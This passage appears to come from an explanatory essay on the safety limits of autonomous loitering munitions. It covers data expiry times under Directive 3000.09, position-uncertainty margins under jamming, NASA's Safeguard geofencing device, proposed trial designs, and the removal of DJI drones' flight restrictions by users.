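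The rule in Directive 3000.09 takes effect in this case only if the designer treats old data as a reason for doubt. Otherwise, according to its stored data, the munition can complete the engagement within the intended limits, because the truck is inside the permitted area and outside every stored no-fire area.

An expiry time does that, and a staff can estimate a suitable one. Suppose new restrictions that would cover a given target appear at random at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that one has appeared during t hours without an update is 1 − e^(−rt). If a wrongful attack is 50 times as bad as a lost target, as in the earlier example of the silent owner, continuing is the better choice only while that chance is below 1 in 51. The longest acceptable age of the data, in hours, is therefore

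T = −ln(1 − 1/51) / r, or about 0.02 / r.

| Average time between new restrictions on a given target | Longest acceptable age of the data |
|---|---|
| 50 hours, as in an empty desert | 59 minutes |
| 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| 2 hours, as when civilians are fleeing | 2.4 minutes |

At 14:15 the munition's data are 7 minutes old. The munition attacks and may kill the families if the staff expected one new restriction in 10 hours, but holds if they expected one in 2 hours. Its software is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how well the staff predicted before launch how civilians would move. A ratio of 50 to 1 is also a moral judgement that somebody has to make and defend.

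Jamming may block satellite navigation as well as the link. Suppose the uncertainty about the munition's position then grows by 50 metres every minute, and its small warhead requires a further 100-metre buffer. At 14:15 the munition needs a margin of 450 metres from every edge, which leaves 60 percent of the permitted square. By 14:25 only 28 percent is left, and by 14:35 about 8 percent. A program that applies this margin shrinks the permitted area as the uncertainty grows. Matching the camera's view to a stored map can slow the loss, but this is less reliable over snow or open desert.

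A reasonable rule would have this munition continue while its data and position are good enough, hold once either has expired, and abort when its fuel runs low. A commander under attack may want a longer expiry time, but should have to set it under their own name before launch, because nobody can change it after the link fails.

### Testing an enforced area in flight

Work on unarmed drones covers part of this problem. NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a device that stores permitted and forbidden areas, predicts where the drone is heading, and can cut the power before the drone crosses a boundary. It runs separately from the autopilot because a fault in the autopilot should not also disable the check on it. NASA has demonstrated Safeguard in flight.

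Such a device has to act well before the drone reaches the edge. A drone that loses power at 120 metres falls for about 5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. At 20 metres a second, it travels another 100 metres forward in that time. A munition has a similar limit at the end of its flight. If its final dive takes 10 seconds and it cannot pull out, a no-fire area received during the dive comes too late, even with a perfect link.

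NASA's demonstrations show that a small aircraft can avoid crossing a stored boundary, but they did not test target selection or much of what an enemy might do. A trial for a loitering munition would need to test both. Testers could put decoy trucks on either side of each boundary, add a no-fire area at random times after launch, and jam the link and satellite signals in some flights. They should publish how often the munition selected a forbidden decoy, how far off its position estimate was, and how many permitted targets it passed over.

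The trial should also include someone who tries to remove the limits. For years DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, equipped them with software that stopped them from flying in places such as airports. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. By then, Russian soldiers in Ukraine had been flying DJI drones with altered software that removed the restrictions altogether.
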